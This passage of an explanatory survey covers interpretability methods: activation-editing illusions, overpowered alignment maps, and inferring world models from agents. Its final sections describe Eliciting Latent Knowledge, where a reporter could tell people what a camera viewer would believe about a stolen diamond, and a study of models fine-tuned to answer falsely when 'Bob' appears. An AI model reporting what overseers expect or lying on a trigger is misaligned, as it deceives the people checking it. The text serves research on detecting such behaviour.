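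Suppose the input is 2 and we want the network to behave as if the input were 4. Copying h₃ from a run on 4 gives (2, 0, 4), and the output is 4. But we can also copy along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 2 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so this edit adds 1 to both. The hidden numbers become (3, 1, 2), and the output is again 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. The second edit works because it takes a difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and adds half of it to h₂, which does affect the output but is normally always 0. It leaves h₃, which normally determines the output, at 2.

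Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can complete "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads detect the repeated name's position and pass it to later heads. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction along which copying activations best produces the outputs a hypothesis predicts. They applied it to the residual stream and to a feedforward block that seemed to contribute little. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each edit removed. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed.

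| What the edit copies | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the activations | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction, minus the part that the next weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

Copying the whole feedforward block slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. As in the tiny network, most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that the next weights map to zero. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect when the corresponding part was removed.

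Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that even h₃ in the tiny network would fail the test in the last row. The part of h₃'s direction that the output doesn't ignore is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this vector raises the output from 2 to only 2.4. But the formula for copying along a direction assumes a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Wu and colleagues say that correcting the length would make the result worse, but the calculation gives an output of 4, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because its remaining part points the same way. The tiny network is too small for this test because its output depends on a single combination of the hidden numbers, whereas the next weights in GPT-2's feedforward block use up to 768 combinations.

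Wu and colleagues also note that the edit to the feedforward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three effects of this size would together change the answer. The two sides largely agree about what the edits do. Wu and colleagues think the result reflects how the network's representations are arranged. They may be right, but the result isn't evidence that the network normally uses the edited direction.

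Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler check that compares each edit with copying the whole activation vector. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. This is exact in the tiny network, where the misleading direction changes the output by +2, the direction perpendicular to it in the plane of h₁ and h₂ changes it by −2, and h₃ changes it by +2, for a total of +2. The misleading edit therefore isolates one of two effects that normally cancel.

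A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often selects such parts because its usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. On a film-review task in a small Qwen model, a single direction in the last layer moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the objective to match the network's own effect. In GPT-2, even the better direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (141% versus 124%).

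Edits can also produce combinations of activations that never occur naturally. In an example from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc although each coordinate is within its natural range. They found that several common methods, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, shift activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute.

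An edit's distance from natural activations is a poor warning that it works through a pathway the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the researchers knew which successful edits relied on one. On a pronoun task, those edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful edits. Forcing later neurons back into their natural range and checking whether the effect survived was a better test, but it was unreliable when the pathway kept every neuron within its range.

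In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions the model normally uses. Most of the Othello and taxi edits used directions from probes or averages that had not been trained to change the output. The edits also produced the right moves for many boards and intersections, which an accidental pathway is unlikely to do.

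Researchers can be more confident in an edit if two independent methods identify the same representation. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) studies transformers that receive a maze as a list of connected squares and output a path through it. Earlier work had struggled to edit connections found by linear probes, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders instead. They first compared the features active in mazes with and without a particular connection. But changing a connection can also change the solution, so the comparison also picked up features of the path. They therefore trained decision trees to predict each connection and kept the features the trees relied on.

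An analysis of the attention heads that build the representation of the maze agreed with the features. Editing the features changed the path, which confirmed that the network uses them. Edits that added a connection worked better than edits that removed one.

### Maps that can fit anything

An editing test changes the state encoded in a network's activations and checks what the network predicts next. This requires a map between activations and states, and almost any network can pass the test if the map is powerful enough.

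Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for tests that use a reversible map to turn activations into the variables of an algorithm. The researcher replaces one variable, turns the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The network passes if its output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. If the map can be any reversible function, one exists that makes the network pass perfectly for any algorithm, provided that:

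- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite;
- every layer retains enough information to identify the input;
- every layer could produce any output, given suitable activations;
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched to the layers in order;
- the network solves the same task as the algorithm.

This can happen with the walker. Suppose a network recounts all the moves at each step, and its activations are just the list of moves. An unrestricted map can look up the position for each list. To set the position to 4, it swaps in a list that ends at 4, such as R R R. If we then supply L, the network counts the new list and arrives at 3, as the transition rule requires. The network would pass the test for every position and move without ever updating a position, because the map changes the list of moves.

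Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. On the task about Mary and John, they trained a nonlinear map that aligned an algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia language models whose weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem. With a linear map, the alignment score rose roughly as the model learned the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test informative again, but only if the network represents the state linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there are no known nonlinear representations of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but the paper cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments with linear maps, the edited network matched the algorithm more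 often than the unedited network solved the task, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

Other restrictions help whether or not the map is linear. Researchers can fit the map to states alone, before they see the results of any edits, and repeat the test on a network with random weights. They can also test the map on unfamiliar material. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. The location of the edit matters especially for a transition rule. If researchers change only the vector at the current step and leave the record of earlier moves alone, the map can't substitute a different history.

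Even a strict test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "A or B, but not both". A network could do this by combining "A or B" with "A and B", or by combining "A without B" with "B without A". They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both fitted it perfectly, each in several different places. One of their criteria has the same form as transition consistency, but with decoding in place of encoding.

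Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Labelling Othello discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white describes the same game differently, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two. For a finite-state machine, the legal sequences also determine the smallest possible transition table, apart from the names of the states, by the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Two perfect explanations of the walker's moves must therefore agree on where R leads from 3, but they can still differ on whether the network updates a position or recounts the moves. Only edits inside the network can show which it does.

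### From the tested cases to the rest

If 1,000 randomly chosen transitions are all correct, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. But even at 0.3% per step, about a quarter of 100-step rollouts would contain a mistake. High decoding accuracy doesn't reduce this uncertainty, as the experiment with noise in the pole-balancing simulator showed.

The calculation also covers only cases like those in the test. For example, the transformer that wrote out each state of a 60-state machine failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on. For a small machine, researchers can test every entry in the transition table, but they should also reach each state through different input sequences.

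Edits can show which part of a network fails to generalise. The maze networks could handle mazes with more connections than any in training when researchers switched on the extra connections in the activations, but failed when those connections were in the input. Their ability to use a maze representation therefore generalised further than their ability to form one. Similarly, the taxi network did better when researchers supplied its position.

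### Recovering transitions from an agent's choices

A researcher can also learn about an agent's transition rule without examining its activations. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at achieving varied goals, its choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment.

Suppose the floor is slippery, so that R moves the walker from 2 to 3 with probability p and otherwise leaves it at 2. We ask the agent to try this move ten times, returning to 2 after each success. Its goal can be to succeed either at most k times or more than k times, and it indicates its choice by its first action. It can't influence p, so it should choose whichever goal is more likely to be met.

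If p is 0.7, the probability of at most 6 successes is 35%, and the probability of at most 7 is 62%. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. If it switches there, we can infer that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other, so that it can return for another attempt. It must also achieve long, composite goals at close to the best possible rate. The estimates improve as the goals get longer and the agent gets better. The argument doesn't work for agents that are good only at goals they can achieve in one step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability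 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to the conditions in its title.

The theorem shows that one can work out the probabilities from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. It doesn't show that the agent stores the probabilities or computes with them. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, but it would have no internal update for an edit to reveal. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network that only predicts sequences and has no goals. Activations and choices are therefore different kinds of evidence, and a researcher who has both could check whether the decoded rule matches the one implied by the agent's choices.

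Some agents learn a value for each action in each state, which is the total reward they expect after taking that action. Different transition rules can produce identical values. Suppose the walker is rewarded for reaching position 3 quickly. Positions 2 and 4 are both one step away, so the values would be the same if R led from 1 to 4 instead of 2. With a second goal at position 5, the two rules would produce different values, because position 2 is three steps from that goal and position 4 is only one.

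*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) presents a method for recovering transition probabilities from an agent's learned values. The Bellman equation says that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Agents normally use it to learn values from the transitions they experience. The researchers instead hold the learned values fixed and search for transition probabilities that satisfy the equation for every goal. They prove that only one set of probabilities fits under certain conditions on the goals and rewards, and report that a few goals can be enough in practice. Errors in the learned values carry over into the recovered probabilities.

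Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) face the same problem in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They changed one fact at a time in states from the survival game Crafter, such as how much water or food was available, and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. They conclude that the part of the agent that makes this estimate contains a world model. But the estimate could fall when water is scarce just because scarcity preceded low rewards in training, without the agent representing how one state leads to the next.

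### When nobody knows the state variables

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labels for the state, but their features may be incomplete or differ from the variables the network uses. In Othello, they recovered only a small fraction of the board.

Transitions provide a partial check on whether a set of features captures the whole state of a deterministic process. If it does, the current features and the action should determine the next features. If two moments have the same features and action but different next features, something is missing. The ball's position alone would fail this check in Breakout. A set of features that passes may still be incomplete, like the encoding that records only whether the walker's position is odd or even.

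Labels cause a deeper problem when the network represents facts that people can't check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem. Its main example is a network that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. A second network, the reporter, receives the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they believe they know the answer.

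Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter says the diamond is gone and the second says it is still there. People labelling this case from the video would also say it is still there, so more training of the same kind could favour the wrong reporter.

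Christiano and colleagues considered several solutions and looked for a case where each would fail. Better labels, perhaps from people assisted by AI, help only until the predictor can represent a form of tampering that those people don't understand. Favouring simple or fast reporters may fail if the predictor's representation is very different from human concepts, because a reporter that imitates a person may then be simpler or faster than one that translates the representation. Restricting the reporter to a linear probe has a similar weakness, because a predictor that models people may also represent their beliefs linearly.

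Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2023). They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a direction in the activations that gave each pair confident probabilities adding up to 1, since exactly one of the two should be true. This often identified correct answers. But many other properties also divide statements from their negations consistently, including whether a particular person believes them. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that features other than knowledge can also meet the method's conditions, and in their experiments the method often found a conspicuous but irrelevant feature of the text.

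Mallen and colleagues got more encouraging results the same year with language models fine-tuned to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained on easier questions without "Bob" could often decode the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. On harder questions, the best method recovered 75% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts. This shows that a probe can separate what a model represents from what it outputs. However, the researchers knew all the right answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether probes work when the people providing the labels are fooled.

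In principle, a known transition rule could help distinguish the two reporters. Stealing the diamond changes where it is, but doesn't change what the viewer believes if the camera is showing a photograph of it. A reporter whose answer stays the same after the theft is therefore tracking the viewer's belief. To run this test, researchers would have to recognise the theft and the photograph in the predictor's activations without relying on labels from people who had seen only the video. That is easy in an artificial world where they control every event, but recognising tampering that nobody has thought of is the problem the reporter was meant to solve.
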